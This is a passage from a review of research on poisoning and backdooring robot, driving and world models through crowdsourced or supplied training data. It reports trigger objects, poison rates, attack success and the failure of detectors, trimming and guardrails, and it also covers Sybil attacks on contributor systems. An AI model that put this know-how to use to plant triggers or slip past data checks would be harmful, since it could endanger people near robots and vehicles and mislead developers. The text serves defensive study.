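A contributor who knew the model well might do better. In one group of simulated tasks, Huang and colleagues kept a trigger they had adapted to the model but let the clean and poisoned data update the same parameters, as in ordinary training. The robot completed the attacker's task in 69 percent of trials. Many VLA models are public, so this knowledge is not hard to get.

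The attacker also needs the trigger to be present when the trained robot is in use. Someone has to include a trigger word in an instruction to the robot, or move the arm into a trigger starting pose. An anonymous contributor in another country may have no way to do either. A trigger object is easier to introduce, since anyone who can enter the room can leave one there.

None of these teams has tested the whole route from a public upload to a working robot. That would mean poisoning a few datasets in a large mixed collection, applying the developer's filters and rewritten instructions, training a model on the result, fine-tuning it on an owner's clean episodes, and then testing it with the trigger. Cost may be one reason, since the original SmolVLA project used about 30,000 GPU hours.

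## Experiments with physical objects placed in recorded scenes

Someone can change a model's training data without editing any files by placing an object in front of the camera. For example, a contributor might leave an unusual object on a table and then film a task there. The recording is genuine, but the model may learn a false link between the object and a movement or a label (the answer that the training data gives for an image).

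Whether it learns such a link depends largely on who supplies the label. If honest annotators label every scene *s* correctly, then

P(label | *s*, object) = P(label | *s*),

and the object adds no information. If the attacker also supplies the labels, every scene with the object can carry the same wrong one, and the object then works like the triggers in the poisoned robot demonstrations. Most of the published experiments give the attacker this power. A passer-by who places an object usually does not have it.

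### Faces, and objects already in public pictures

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) took 535 ordinary pictures of ten volunteers and 2,670 pictures of the same people wearing one of seven everyday items. They then trained three face-recognition models on mixtures of both kinds of picture, labeling every picture that showed a chosen item with the same wrong person's name.

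When 25 percent of the training pictures were poisoned, six of the seven items made the models give the wrong name in at least 94 percent of tests, except that one item reached only 81 percent on one model. The seventh item was weaker, apparently because of where it appeared in the picture. The poisoning had a negligible effect on one model's accuracy on ordinary pictures. In the other two models, some items lowered that accuracy from almost 100 percent to about 90, which a developer might notice, though the team calls this effect negligible too.

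Few strangers could supply a quarter of a large dataset, so the team also simulated a dishonest crowdworker who supplied less. It added its volunteers' pictures to those of 65 public figures and poisoned a quarter of the volunteers' pictures. Four of the six stronger items still succeeded at least 97 percent of the time, and the other two succeeded 85 and 68 percent of the time. However, the test assumed that the crowdworker could label a volunteer's picture with a public figure's name.

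Two tools for finding poisoned training pictures caught only 41 to 54 percent of them, and one also flagged most of the clean pictures. Wenger and colleagues found that physical objects activate many of the same parts of the network as ordinary pictures do, so the poisoned pictures do not stand out.

Because taking thousands of photographs is laborious, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, looked for objects that already recur in ImageNet and Open Images, two large public collections of labelled pictures. They found many that could serve as triggers, but only if pictures containing them were relabelled; models trained on the original labels never gave the intended wrong answer. When relabelled pictures made up 20 percent of the Open Images training data, the models gave that answer in 68 percent of tests, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from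 79 to 72 percent. Someone who controls the labels may therefore not need to place an object in the scene.

One detection method found about 65 percent of the relabelled pictures, but removing them reduced the attack's success by only 4 percent on average. The relabelled pictures it missed help explain the small reduction, since they would still make up about 8 percent of the remaining data if the method removed no clean pictures.

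Models can also learn false cues without an attacker. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found 315 cues that worked like backdoor triggers in 56 normally trained models from the internet. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65. A strange cue in a robot's model is therefore weak evidence that somebody planted it.

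### When the labels are correct

A contributor who cannot change labels can still choose which scenes contain the object. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of bends in the road, half of them to the left, and the object appears in 50 pictures, all of left bends. Every label is correct, yet

P(left | object) = 1 and P(left | no object) = 450/950 ≈ 0.47.

The model may learn to treat the object as a sign of a left bend, but the bend itself is also a cue. If the object later appears beside a right bend, the two cues conflict, and the model may well rely on the bend rather than the object. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), a paper on image recognition, reports that attacks with correct labels generally need a higher poison rate and still succeed less often.

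*Narcissus* (2022) describes an attack that keeps the labels correct, needs control of 0.05 percent of the data or less, and works when the trigger appears in the physical world. However, the attack depends on adding a specially computed pattern to the training images, so an unaltered recording of an ordinary object would not reproduce it.

### Lane markings and driving advice

Lane-detection software marks the edges of the lane in a camera image so that a car can steer between them. It learns from images on which annotators have drawn the correct edges. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) assumed the attacker was a dishonest data or annotation vendor. The researchers edited ordinary roadside objects into 20 to 100 of 3,626 training images (0.6 to 2.8 percent) and redrew the lane edges in those images in the wrong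 direction.

The team measured the angle between the true direction of travel and the direction implied by the model's lane edges. With 20 poisoned images, the average error when the objects were present was 16 to 25 degrees, depending on the model, compared with 1 to 3 degrees for unpoisoned models. Using 100 poisoned images increased the error by no more than 5 degrees. Performance on ordinary images hardly changed.

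In another version, the team altered the image files so that the model trained on a different picture from the one a person saw. The annotations looked correct to anyone checking them. The errors were 21 to 35 degrees. This attack requires altered files, so it is not a staged scene either.

Han and colleagues also tested two real vehicles. One detected a right bend as a left one, turned left and hit the trees beside the road. The researchers describe individual drives but give no success rate over repeated drives, so the tests show that the attack can work on a real vehicle but not how reliably.

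Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model to generate written driving advice, then convert it into commands for the car. Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, trained such models on 3,000 road images with an object edited in and 3,000 matching clean ones. For the edited images, they rewrote the advice to recommend sudden braking or acceleration. They then tested one model on real photographs, without a car acting on the output, and it produced the dangerous advice for 65 to 92 percent of them, depending on the object and the advice.

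The attacker in Ni and colleagues' study supplies the finished model and so controls the images, the answers and the training. This is more control than the vendor has in Han and colleagues' study, and far more than a passer-by has. Further training on 3,000 clean images greatly reduced the attack's effect, but Ni and colleagues note that this takes almost as much work as fine-tuning a clean model.

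Both teams made their training data by editing objects into existing pictures rather than staging scenes, and a provenance check might detect such edits. The results probably apply to staged scenes with equally wrong labels, because in Wenger and colleagues' face study, models trained on edited pictures also responded to the real objects.

### Light, viewpoint and distance

In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how much changes in sunlight, shadow and viewing angle weaken a backdoor triggered by a physical object. They repeated Han and colleagues' attack on four lane-detection models, then compared it with their own, which varied the trigger's appearance and position during training and simulated different weather and light. Both attacks poisoned 10 percent of the images and changed the lane annotations.

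The score is the share of lane points that the model placed where the attacker wanted them. These are averages over the four models:

| Change from the original test | Fixed trigger | Varied trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 93% |
| Position | 57% | 81% |
| Viewpoint | 62% | 93% |
| Apparent size | 88% | 88% |
| Sunlight | 53% | 92% |
| Shadow | 56% | 93% |
| Rain | 78% | 92% |
| Snow | 62% | 92% |

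A score of about 53 percent probably means the attack had no effect, because two simpler attacks got that score on one model under every condition, including the original. If so, sunlight almost completely disabled the fixed trigger. Apparent size, which changes with distance, had much less effect.

Some of the fixed trigger's fragility was deliberate, because Han and colleagues wanted it to work only in one arrangement so that ordinary objects on the road would not set it off. The varied trigger could go off by accident because it resembles something that occurs naturally on roads.

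Zhang and colleagues also drove a small robot along a straight indoor track 180 times at 1 kilometre per hour. It left its lane in 75 to 95 percent of runs with the trigger and 5 to 10 percent without it. The attack succeeded least often under bright light. Ni and colleagues' driving model was more likely to miss the trigger in complicated surroundings, such as a street with many bicycles.

Developers collect varied data to make robots more reliable, but variety can make a false link more reliable as well. If many contributors film the same object from different angles and at different times of day, they provide much of the variation that Zhang and colleagues had to create. Honest contributors can also weaken the link by filming the object in scenes with correct labels. If *m* pictures of the object have the wrong label and *h* have the right one, then

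P(wrong label | object) = *m*/(*m* + *h*).

With 50 wrong and 450 right, only 10 percent are wrong. None of these studies measured which effect is larger in a real crowdsourced collection.

### Labels from software and from behaviour

Human annotators are a barrier to an attacker who can only place objects, but automatic labelling can remove that barrier. If software labels the images, the attacker can arrange a scene that the software mislabels, and the wrong label enters the dataset without the attacker having access to the labels. Software also tends to repeat its mistakes, which makes the wrong labels more consistent and easier for a model to learn. None of the experiments described here tested the whole attack, from the staged scene to the trained robot.

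In imitation learning, the recorded movement is the label, so the person who performs the task controls the label. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, using two industrial arms that sorted parts and packed items. They altered five demonstrations, a poison rate of 10 percent, by adding a common workshop object away from the task and changing the movements so that the arm would drop an item while lifting it. The arms made the intended mistake in 36 of 40 runs with the object in view and completed the task in 37 of 40 runs without it.

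The researchers changed the movements in existing demonstrations, but a dishonest operator could have physically made the same movements, in which case the images and motion log would both be genuine. Checking whether each demonstration completed its task should catch a dropped part, though it might miss a less obvious mistake.

The team also tried a defence that looks for suspicious objects away from the task and hides them from the model. With the trigger present, the robot made the attacker's intended mistake in one of five runs, compared with three or four of five after fine-tuning on clean data. Five runs are too few to measure the difference precisely, and the defence would miss a trigger on an object the robot has to handle.

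Other robot studies also give the attacker control over the demonstrations. In *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (2025), Zhou, Xiao and colleagues put physical objects into training data to make a robot pursue the attacker's goal. In a simulation in *TMT* (2026), a robot with this backdoor was supposed to put two grocery items in a basket but picked up and carried the attacker's object instead. *When Attention Betrays* (2026), a study of defences, poisoned 60% of its real-robot demonstrations, a far larger share than an anonymous contributor could expect to supply to a large collection.

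A passer-by may influence the demonstrator's movements without controlling them. If drivers steer around an object left near the road, a model trained on their driving may learn to do the same. This behavior is sensible unless the model also swerves when the object is not in the way.

### Signs that mislead a finished robot

A misleading sign can affect a robot whose training data was clean. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested such signs on models that interpret both images and language. The attacker could query the model and knew its task but had no access to its training data. The signs succeeded in up to 95.5 percent of tests on tracking objects from a drone and up to 81.8 percent of tests on driving. On a small robotic car, the success rate reached at least 87 percent. UC Santa Cruz's 2026 account of the study, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled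 robots*, reports that the printed signs worked in different lighting.

Simple signs did not always work. In two examples, a driving model correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a visible sign telling it to go ahead.

People nearby can read a sign but may see nothing odd about a trigger object. An attack on a finished robot can also lead to poisoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* that the robot may store the attack's result as legitimate experience. If the developer later trains on that record, the robot's mistaken movement becomes the label.

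## Experiments on world models trained or run on poisoned data

Unlike a VLA model, which learns to choose movements, a world model learns to predict their outcomes. False outcomes in the data can mislead it even when every recorded movement was right. A robot that relies on the model may then take a bad action because the model predicts a good result.

### From a wrong prediction to a wrong action

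Many world models train on transitions, which are records of single steps. Each transition contains the state before the step (*s*), the action (*a*) and the state afterwards (*s*′). Training adjusts the model *P* to minimise

Σ ‖*s*′ − *P*(*s*, *a*)‖²,

the total squared error of its predictions. Suppose that a share *p* of the records for one action in one state show a false outcome *f*, while the rest show the true outcome *t*. The prediction with the smallest error is the weighted average:

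*P*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *p*)*t* + *pf*.

If 10 percent of those records are false, the prediction moves a tenth of the way from the true outcome to the false one. A neural network also applies what it learns about one state to similar states, so the error can spread beyond the altered records.

A planner adds up the reward that the model predicts for each possible sequence of actions, picks the sequence with the highest total, has the robot carry out its first action, and then plans again. A prediction error matters only if it changes the planner's choice. If two routes are worth 10 and 9, underestimating the second by 5 changes nothing, but overestimating it by 2 makes the robot take the worse route. Planners are prone to overestimates that change the choice, because a search for the highest total tends to find actions that the model rates too highly.

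In imagined practice, a controller trains inside the world model, as a pilot trains in a flight simulator. The robot may not need the world model afterwards, but its controller keeps whatever behavior it learned there.

A developer can also use the world model to generate videos of a robot doing tasks and train a VLA model on them as if they were real demonstrations. Liu and colleagues point out that one poisoned generator could produce many bad examples this way and so affect robots that never trained on the original poisoned data. They also warn that if a world model checks a robot's planned actions for safety, a false prediction could let a dangerous action through. The experiments below do not test such a checker.

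*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, separates results into four levels: the model's predictions, the plans based on them, the actions carried out, and the system's safety as it is used over time. A result at one level does not establish a result at the next. A distorted prediction may leave the plan unchanged, and an independent safety system may stop a bad plan before the robot moves.

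### Altered records of what happened next

*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tests how poisoned data affects planning, using an attack called SWAAP. The researchers took world models trained on a million clean transitions from simulated tasks, such as making a humanoid figure walk. They then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 new transitions, as a developer might after collecting experience from a deployed robot. The attacker could change only the recorded outcome, in up to 10 percent (500) of the new transitions.

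This attacker is much more powerful than an anonymous contributor. In the main tests, the attacker knows the model's parameters and training method and can collect clean experience for comparison. The attacker also writes the false outcomes in the model's internal representation of a scene, whereas a contributor can only upload images. Hu and colleagues have in mind an insider or someone who has broken into the data-logging system, and they describe the tests as a worst case.

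SWAAP first searches for a world model that predicts fairly accurately but would lead the planner to poor actions. It then chooses false outcomes that make ordinary fine-tuning push the developer's model toward that harmful one. It keeps the alterations about as large as the clean model's normal prediction errors so they do not stand out.

The results are average returns, meaning the total reward a simulated robot collects in one attempt. Across twelve tasks, the return fell by between 4 and 25 percent. Six of them show the range:

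| Simulated task | Return after clean training | Return after poisoning | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, running | 637 | 478 | 25% |
| Hand, twirling a pen | 3,574 | 2,771 | 22% |
| Arm, soccer | 1,724 | 1,479 | 14% |
| Humanoid, walking | 868 | 775 | 11% |
| Arm, pushing an object | 1,784 | 1,641 | 8% |
| Cheetah, running | 838 | 806 | 4% |

A developer might well overlook the smaller declines, but they are less harmful. In the pen task, results varied so much between repeated runs that the size of the decline is uncertain.

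For comparison, the team ran a version of the attack that steered the world model toward a randomly distorted one. SWAAP did more damage in ten of the twelve tasks, but in the pushing task the random version lowered the return further, to 1,476. A world model can therefore be fragile enough that random errors do as much harm as targeted ones.

Errors can also grow when a planner predicts further ahead, because each predicted state becomes the starting point for the next prediction. In one set of walking tests, poisoning lowered the return from 855 to 594 when the planner predicted three steps ahead, and from 687 to 49 at six steps. At nine steps, even the clean model failed.

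The simulated robots carried out the plans, so these results cover executed actions, but no physical robot was involved. The team also tested a world model that works from camera images. With 15 percent of the data poisoned, its success rate on a pushing task fell from 92 to 77 percent.

### What the defences did against SWAAP

Hu and colleagues tested a residual detector, which compares each recorded outcome with a clean model's prediction and adds up the differences over the whole recording. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.509 on the pushing task and 0.520 on the walking task. In the pushing task, it flagged 8 percent of poisoned recordings and 6 percent of clean ones. The walking test had only ten recordings of each kind, and the detector flagged one poisoned recording and one clean one.

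SWAAP limits the quantity that this detector measures, so a score near chance is unsurprising. The score rose to 0.864 on the pushing task against a less cautious version of the attack, but the detector still flagged only 40 percent of the poisoned recordings. A detector that measured something else might do better, and Hu and colleagues do not rule that out.

Trimming made the damage worse. This method repeatedly discards the transitions that fit a clean model worst, here 20 percent of them, and trains on the rest. In walking tests with a stronger version of the attack than the one in the table, the return fell from 521 without trimming to 183 with it. The team suspects that trimming removed clean transitions and kept the poisoned ones. Even if every discarded transition was clean, the poison rate would have risen only from 10 to 12.5 percent. That increase alone seems too small to explain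 the result, because the return was still 317 when the team poisoned 20 percent of the data without trimming. Trimming may also have removed the transitions best able to correct the model. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because scores varied widely between attempts and the team did not repeat the training.

Adding clean data partly restored performance. When the team kept the number of poisoned transitions at 500 but increased the dataset from 5,000 to 25,000 transitions, the return rose from 521 to 679, compared with about 866 for a clean model. The poison rate was then only 2 percent, yet the return was lower than the 739 measured with 250 poisoned transitions among 5,000, a rate of 5 percent. The number of poisoned transitions may therefore matter as well as their share, but the difference between 679 and 739 is well within the variation between attempts.

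A developer can also check whether consecutive records agree, because the outcome of one step should be the starting state of the next. An attacker who alters only the outcome creates a mismatch. When Hu and colleagues altered both the outcome and the next starting state so that they matched, at a poison rate of 5 percent, the return in the walking task fell only to 784.

Testing the updated model on fresh, trusted data before using it might catch some cases, such as the pushing task, where poisoning raised the model's relative prediction error from 8 to 17 percent. In the dog-running task, the error rose only from 5.2 to 6.4 percent, even though that task had the largest fall in return.

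### Practising inside a false world

The effect on imagined practice can be much larger when the attack depends on a trigger. In *When the World Lies* (2026), a controller that practised inside a poisoned world model earned a return of 926 normally and 42 when the trigger appeared. A controller that practised inside a clean world model earned 929 and 882, respectively. The attacker finished the attack before the developer chose how to train the controller, and the return with the trigger stayed at 42 when the imagined sequences were three or five times as long. The poisoned controller's actions also pointed almost exactly in the direction the attacker had chosen.

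*TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a malicious supplier who trains the whole world model and then publishes it. In simulated tests, an object in the scene steered the robot toward the supplier's chosen action, and the effect could continue after the object was gone. The model kept at least 98.8 percent of its normal performance. As with *BadVLA*, the risk is to people who use a model that someone else trained.

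*Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who sells recordings of robot demonstrations that look safe. The seller slightly alters the colours in the video. A robot trained directly on the recordings would behave properly, because the alterations take effect only when a developer gives the images to a world model, which is itself clean.

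The seller needs to know the world model in detail, which is plausible because training a large model is so expensive that many developers will use a public one. The alterations also have to be small enough for a person to miss, though the team concedes that it allowed relatively large ones.

Rathbun and colleagues planted a working backdoor in a controller for a simple simulated navigation task. The controller practiced inside a world model, and the team added a trigger to 5 percent of the images from which practice began. The world model's predictions from those images broke down unless the controller chose the attacker's action, so the controller learned to choose it whenever the trigger was in view. The team trained controllers in five separate runs and tested them in the task's ordinary simulator. The controllers took the attacker's action and failed when the trigger was present, but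 otherwise did as well as controllers trained on clean data.

Another world model was harder to exploit. It turned even an image of pure noise into a believable scene, so altered images did not make its predictions break down. The team had to change its method and alter 25 percent of the images before the controllers moved noticeably closer to the attacker's action. On a large model trained on real robot video, the team measured only the damage to the predictions and did not train a controller.

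### Dangerous videos from safe demonstrations

Rathbun and colleagues also tried to contaminate synthetic training data. They used a version of Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a world model that takes starting images and a written instruction and generates a video of a robot following the instruction. The instruction was always safe, such as putting a toy in a gift box. The researchers altered the starting images to try to make the robot in the video handle a dangerous object instead, such as a weapon in the gift-box scene or a metal grater on a plate bound for the microwave.

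There were three scenes with three dangerous objects each. For every combination of object, camera position and type of instruction, the team generated 20 videos and judged them by eye. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Averaged over the nine objects, with the range in brackets, they were:

| Camera position | Vague instruction | Specific instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar to the world model | 42% (5–100%) | 26% (0–95%) |
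| Familiar to the world model | 15% (0–50%) | 4% (0–25%) |

With unaltered images, the dangerous action appeared in about 1 percent of videos.

The attack worked best when the instruction was vague and the camera position was unfamiliar to the model. A developer can reduce the risk by writing specific instructions, but the seller chooses the scene and the camera position, and a small change of angle can look innocent. Success varied just as much between objects. With an unfamiliar camera position and a vague instruction, the attack succeeded 90 percent of the time with a cereal box on the stove, but only 5 percent of the time with a bottle of oil. The team thinks the model was so strongly biased toward picking up certain stove-top objects that it was unreliable even when told directly to pick up others.

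Many of the videos counted as failures would still make poor training data, because the generated scene became incoherent or the robot did not complete the requested task. Some successes were also odd. In one, the grater turned into a steak just before the robot arm picked it up. A VLA model trained on that video would pair the starting image of a grater with the movement for picking it up.

Such changes make automatic checking difficult. When the team asked a vision-language model to label 90 videos that all showed the robot picking up the dangerous object, it labeled about two-thirds correctly overall but only 10 percent of those with the fork. In preliminary tests, Cosmos's own guardrails blocked neither direct requests for dangerous actions nor the videos from altered images, even when those videos were visibly degraded. Rathbun and colleagues think the guardrails exist mainly to catch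 nonsensical video, so a filter designed for robot safety might do better.

The team never produced usable training data for a VLA model. In the generated videos, robots sometimes grasped objects in impossible ways, or objects appeared from nowhere. A second model inferred the robot's movements from each video, and its errors grew sharply in the new scenes. The team suspects that a version of Cosmos with several camera views would have worked better. The experiment shows that altered images can change a model's generated videos, but not that a robot would learn the dangerous behaviour from them. The method was also too unreliable for legitimate use, and a developer who noticed the impossible grasps would have good reason to discard the videos.

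If the process does become reliable, generation will increase the number of bad examples more than their share of the data. Suppose 10 of 1,000 starting images are altered, the developer generates 100 videos from each image, and the attack succeeds 26 percent of the time. This produces 260 dangerous videos, or 0.26 percent of the 100,000 generated. A poisoned generator could do more harm, because it might also produce bad videos from unaltered images.

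### A rider missing from the forecast

Some experimental driving systems predict the next few video frames and use them to plan the car's path. Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026), in *BadDreamer*, poisoned the data used to fine-tune such a world model. Each training example had four observed frames followed by four future frames. In the poisoned examples, they added an oncoming delivery rider to the observed frames but left the future frames unchanged. Because the rider did not appear in the future frames, the model learned to predict that this rider disappears.

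The team then trained the path-planning part of the system on correct driving data, without changing the world model any further. The tests used scenes with the rider visible in all four observed frames:

| Result | Clean fine-tuning | 2.5% poisoned | 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider missing from every predicted frame | 18.8% | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Planned path continues when the car should slow or yield | 17.5% | 83.8% | 90.3% |
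| Both | 12.5% | 70.0% | 86.2% |

Nobody had altered the examples that taught the system to drive, so checking them would not have revealed the fault. Ordinary tests would not have revealed it either, because the poisoned models scored slightly better than the clean one on image quality and the accuracy of their planned paths.

A rider in different clothes disappeared from the forecast 34 percent of the time, and a bicycle in the trigger's colour 40 percent of the time. Shuai and colleagues conclude that the backdoor mainly responds to the intended rider. But in about a quarter of cases the system both lost the rider in different clothes and planned to keep going, so the backdoor could endanger people who have nothing to do with the attack. It would also be easier to find than one that responded only to an exact trigger, because testing with other riders might expose it. The comparison is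 incomplete without a figure for how often the clean model lost the same look-alikes.

This kind of poisoning would be difficult to stage in front of a real camera because riders do not vanish between frames, so the attacker has to edit the video or supply clips someone else edited. A check for objects that disappear without leaving the view might catch the altered examples, but Shuai and colleagues leave detection to future work.

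The team describes one planned path as ending in a collision, but no car or simulator followed the paths, so the experiment did not measure collisions. In a moving car, new camera frames would keep arriving, and the rider might reappear in a later forecast or trigger a separate braking system.

An earlier paper, *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023), poisoned records of vehicles' movements instead of video. It studied software that uses two seconds of a nearby vehicle's movement to predict its path over the next three to six seconds. The attacker could alter 5 percent of the training examples but knew nothing about the developer's model. Each altered example paired an unusual but physically possible movement with a false future path, such as a turn toward the self-driving car. The attacker also changed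 the mapped road so that the false path appeared to follow a lane.

An attack counted as a success if it increased the average prediction error by more than a metre, roughly the room a car has on each side of its lane. Success rates ranged from 74 to 91 percent across six models and two public driving datasets. One of the most accurate models had an average error of 0.66 metres when trained on clean data. When trained on poisoned data, its average error was 0.75 metres on ordinary scenes and 3.67 metres on scenes with the trigger.

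Pourkeshavarz and colleagues call the attack unnoticeable, which is fair for that model but not for all of them. In one combination, the error on ordinary scenes rose from 0.95 to 2.09 metres, which a developer would probably notice when comparing the model with an earlier version. Limiting the attacker's access to half the dataset reduced the success rate on the most accurate model only from 91 to 86 percent.

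They also tried a defence that limits unusually strong training updates and adds noise to them. It lowered attack success from 91.1 to 88.5 percent on one model and from 78.6 to 74.0 percent on another, but it also lowered their measure of ordinary accuracy by about two percentage points. They think it did so little because the poisoned examples were rare but realistic.

Wang and colleagues treat standalone predictors like these as adjacent evidence about world models, because they forecast other vehicles' movements but not the results of the car's own actions. They grade how directly a study tests a world model separately from how close its measured effects come to real actions. *BadDreamer* is more direct, and its effects also come closer to real actions because its false forecasts changed the planned path. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues measured only prediction error. An extra metre of error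 could make a car brake needlessly or swerve, or could have no effect, depending on how the planner uses the forecast.

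## What theory says about how much false data a system can absorb

Each of these experiments tested particular attacks on particular systems, and a cleverer attack might have done more damage. Theory can set limits that hold for every attack, if its assumptions are true. With crowdsourced data, the assumption most likely to fail is that different accounts belong to different people.

### One party, many names

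*The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by Douceur at Microsoft Research, describes a computer whose only information about other participants comes from the messages they send. The computer can determine that two accounts belong to different parties by checking with a trusted authority, testing the accounts itself, or relying on accounts it has already accepted.

A system can test accounts by giving each one a task that uses up some resource, such as a hard puzzle with a time limit, so that one party cannot easily do it for many accounts. But the task must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass as ρ participants. The system must also test all accounts at the same time, or an attacker can reuse the same resources to pass as any number of participants, one after another. A company that checks only at sign-up that each account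 has a real phone is open to this reuse, because an attacker can register many accounts in turn with one phone.

Letting existing accounts vouch for new ones is no safer. If a newcomer needs only *q* accounts to vouch for them, an attacker who gets *q* accounts accepted can add as many more as they like. The graph of meetings proposed for Waze limits this by requiring physical encounters.

Douceur concludes that if a system can tolerate a share φ of false accounts, and each dishonest party runs *g* accounts, the system can tolerate only about φ/*g* dishonest parties. For φ = 50 percent and *g* = 10, that is 5 percent. The exact figure is about 9 percent, because the false accounts also increase the total number of accounts. Among 1,000 people, 91 dishonest people with ten accounts each would have 910 accounts, while the 909 honest people would have 909.

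Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer networks, which have no central authority. A data company runs a central server and could demand identity documents, which would make it the trusted authority. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes such certification as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, but notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each person gets only one identity. In practice, somebody has to check people by hand or in person, which is expensive, and cancel lost and stolen identities. Even perfect certification would not stop one party from paying ten real people to record the same false footage.

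### How far a few reports can move an estimate

Suppose five people measure a passage and report widths of 1.19, 1.20, 1.20, 1.21 and 1.22 metres. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both 1.20. Two false reports of 2.00 metres raise the mean to 1.43, but the median only to 1.21. A planner using the mean might send a delivery robot 1.3 metres wide into the passage, where it would get stuck.

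The breakdown point of an estimator is the share of reports that can be bad before an attacker can move the estimate as far as they like. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) explains that the mean has a breakdown point of 0, because one sufficiently extreme report can move it any distance. The median has a breakdown point of 50 percent. With four false reports against the five honest ones, the median would be 1.22, which is still a width an honest person measured. With six, it would be 2.00. No rule that looks only at the reports can do better, because the reports alone don't show which of two equally large groups is lying.

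False reports can still shift the median when their share is below the breakdown point. If the honest reports had been 1.00, 1.10, 1.20, 1.30 and 1.40 metres, four false reports higher than all of these would have raised the median from 1.20 to 1.40. A minority of false reports can move the median further when the honest data is noisier.

World models trained to minimise squared error learn to predict the mean outcome, so a few extreme false outcomes can shift their predictions a long way. Training them to minimise absolute error makes them predict the median instead, which extreme values affect less.

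### Local majorities

A high breakdown point helps only where honest reports outnumber false ones. Suppose a town has 100,000 reports of passage widths, including 5,000 for a busy arcade and five for a quiet alley. Six false reports would be 0.006 percent of the town's data. In the arcade they would make up about 0.1 percent of reports and barely change the median, but in the alley they would be a majority and could determine it. An attacker would need more than 5,000 false reports to do the same in the arcade. Knowing that 99.99 percent of the whole dataset is genuine therefore doesn't tell a developer whether the alley's estimate is reliable.

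A backdoor exploits the same weakness inside a model. Every example with the trigger is false, so a median offers no protection. Experiments by Huang and colleagues fit this reasoning. One of their four VLA models, OpenVLA-OFT, trains on absolute error. When the team used two earlier attacks to mix 1 percent poisoned demonstrations into ordinary training, that model completed the attacker's task in about 17 percent of trials under each attack. The other three models averaged 12 percent under one attack and 15 percent under the other. Absolute error therefore gave no visible protection, though this is weak evidence because the models also differ in other ways.

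### Learning whom to believe

A median counts every contributor equally, which wastes information if some are careful and others careless. Truth discovery tries to use that information by combining conflicting sources while estimating how reliable each one is (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015, *A Survey on Truth Discovery*). The difficulty is that the system needs the true values to judge who is reliable, but needs to know who is reliable to find the true values.

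Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, explain a common method that solves this by alternating between the two. It starts by giving every contributor the same weight and estimates each value as a weighted average:

*x* = Σ *w*ᵤ*x*ᵤ / Σ *w*ᵤ,

where *x*ᵤ is contributor *u*'s report and *w*ᵤ is the contributor's weight. It then adds up the squared differences between each contributor's reports and the estimates, over everything that person reported, to get a total *D*ᵤ. The new weight is

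*w*ᵤ = log(Σ *D* / *D*ᵤ),

where Σ *D* is the sum over all contributors. Someone who is usually close to the estimates gets a large weight. The method repeats both steps until the numbers settle.

With the seven passage reports, the first estimate is the plain mean, 1.43. The two false reports are furthest from it, so the method gives them less weight, and the next three estimates are 1.30, 1.25 and 1.24. This removes nearly all of the error caused by the attack, without any information about which reports were false.

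Coordinated contributors can exploit this weighting. Suppose five honest people measure 100 passages and are typically off by 5 centimetres at each, which gives each person a total of about 100 × 0.05² = 0.25. Two colluders report the consensus width at 99 passages and overstate the last by 30 centimetres. Their totals are at most 0.3² = 0.09, so they get larger weights than the honest people. At the last passage, the plain mean would be about 9 centimetres too high and the truth discovery estimate about 15 centimetres too high. The median would be off by no more than 5 centimetres.

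Fang and colleagues tested similar attacks on a dataset in which 38 people rated the sentiment of 700 documents from −100 to 100, with ten people rating each document. When 10 percent of the workers were malicious, the average error rose to 93.69. The attack's formula uses squared differences, so this may be a squared error, equivalent to about 10 points rather than 94. The attackers' share of the ratings on a targeted document could also have been well above 10 percent. There were four malicious workers, and if all four rated the document, they supplied 4 of its 14 ratings, or 29 percent.

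One of the team's defences divides the people who reported on an item into groups, takes a weighted average within each group, and then takes the median of those averages. This substantially reduced the errors. But a median is reliable only while most of its inputs are sound, so the defence can fail once malicious workers are in half of the groups.

Collusion is an old problem. *Quality of Information in Mobile Crowdsensing* (2017), a survey of systems that collect readings from people's phones, found it unclear how to deal with participants who create a false consensus, and noted that most research ignored them. *RDPP-TD* (2025) still lists workers who submit similar data as a threat to such systems, because they can distort the result and collect the reward. Resold copies of one recording agree perfectly, so they can have the same effect even when no one intends to deceive.

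### Votes with a guarantee

A defence tested only against known attacks may fail against a new one. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a particular prediction would stay the same after any change to the training data up to a certain size.

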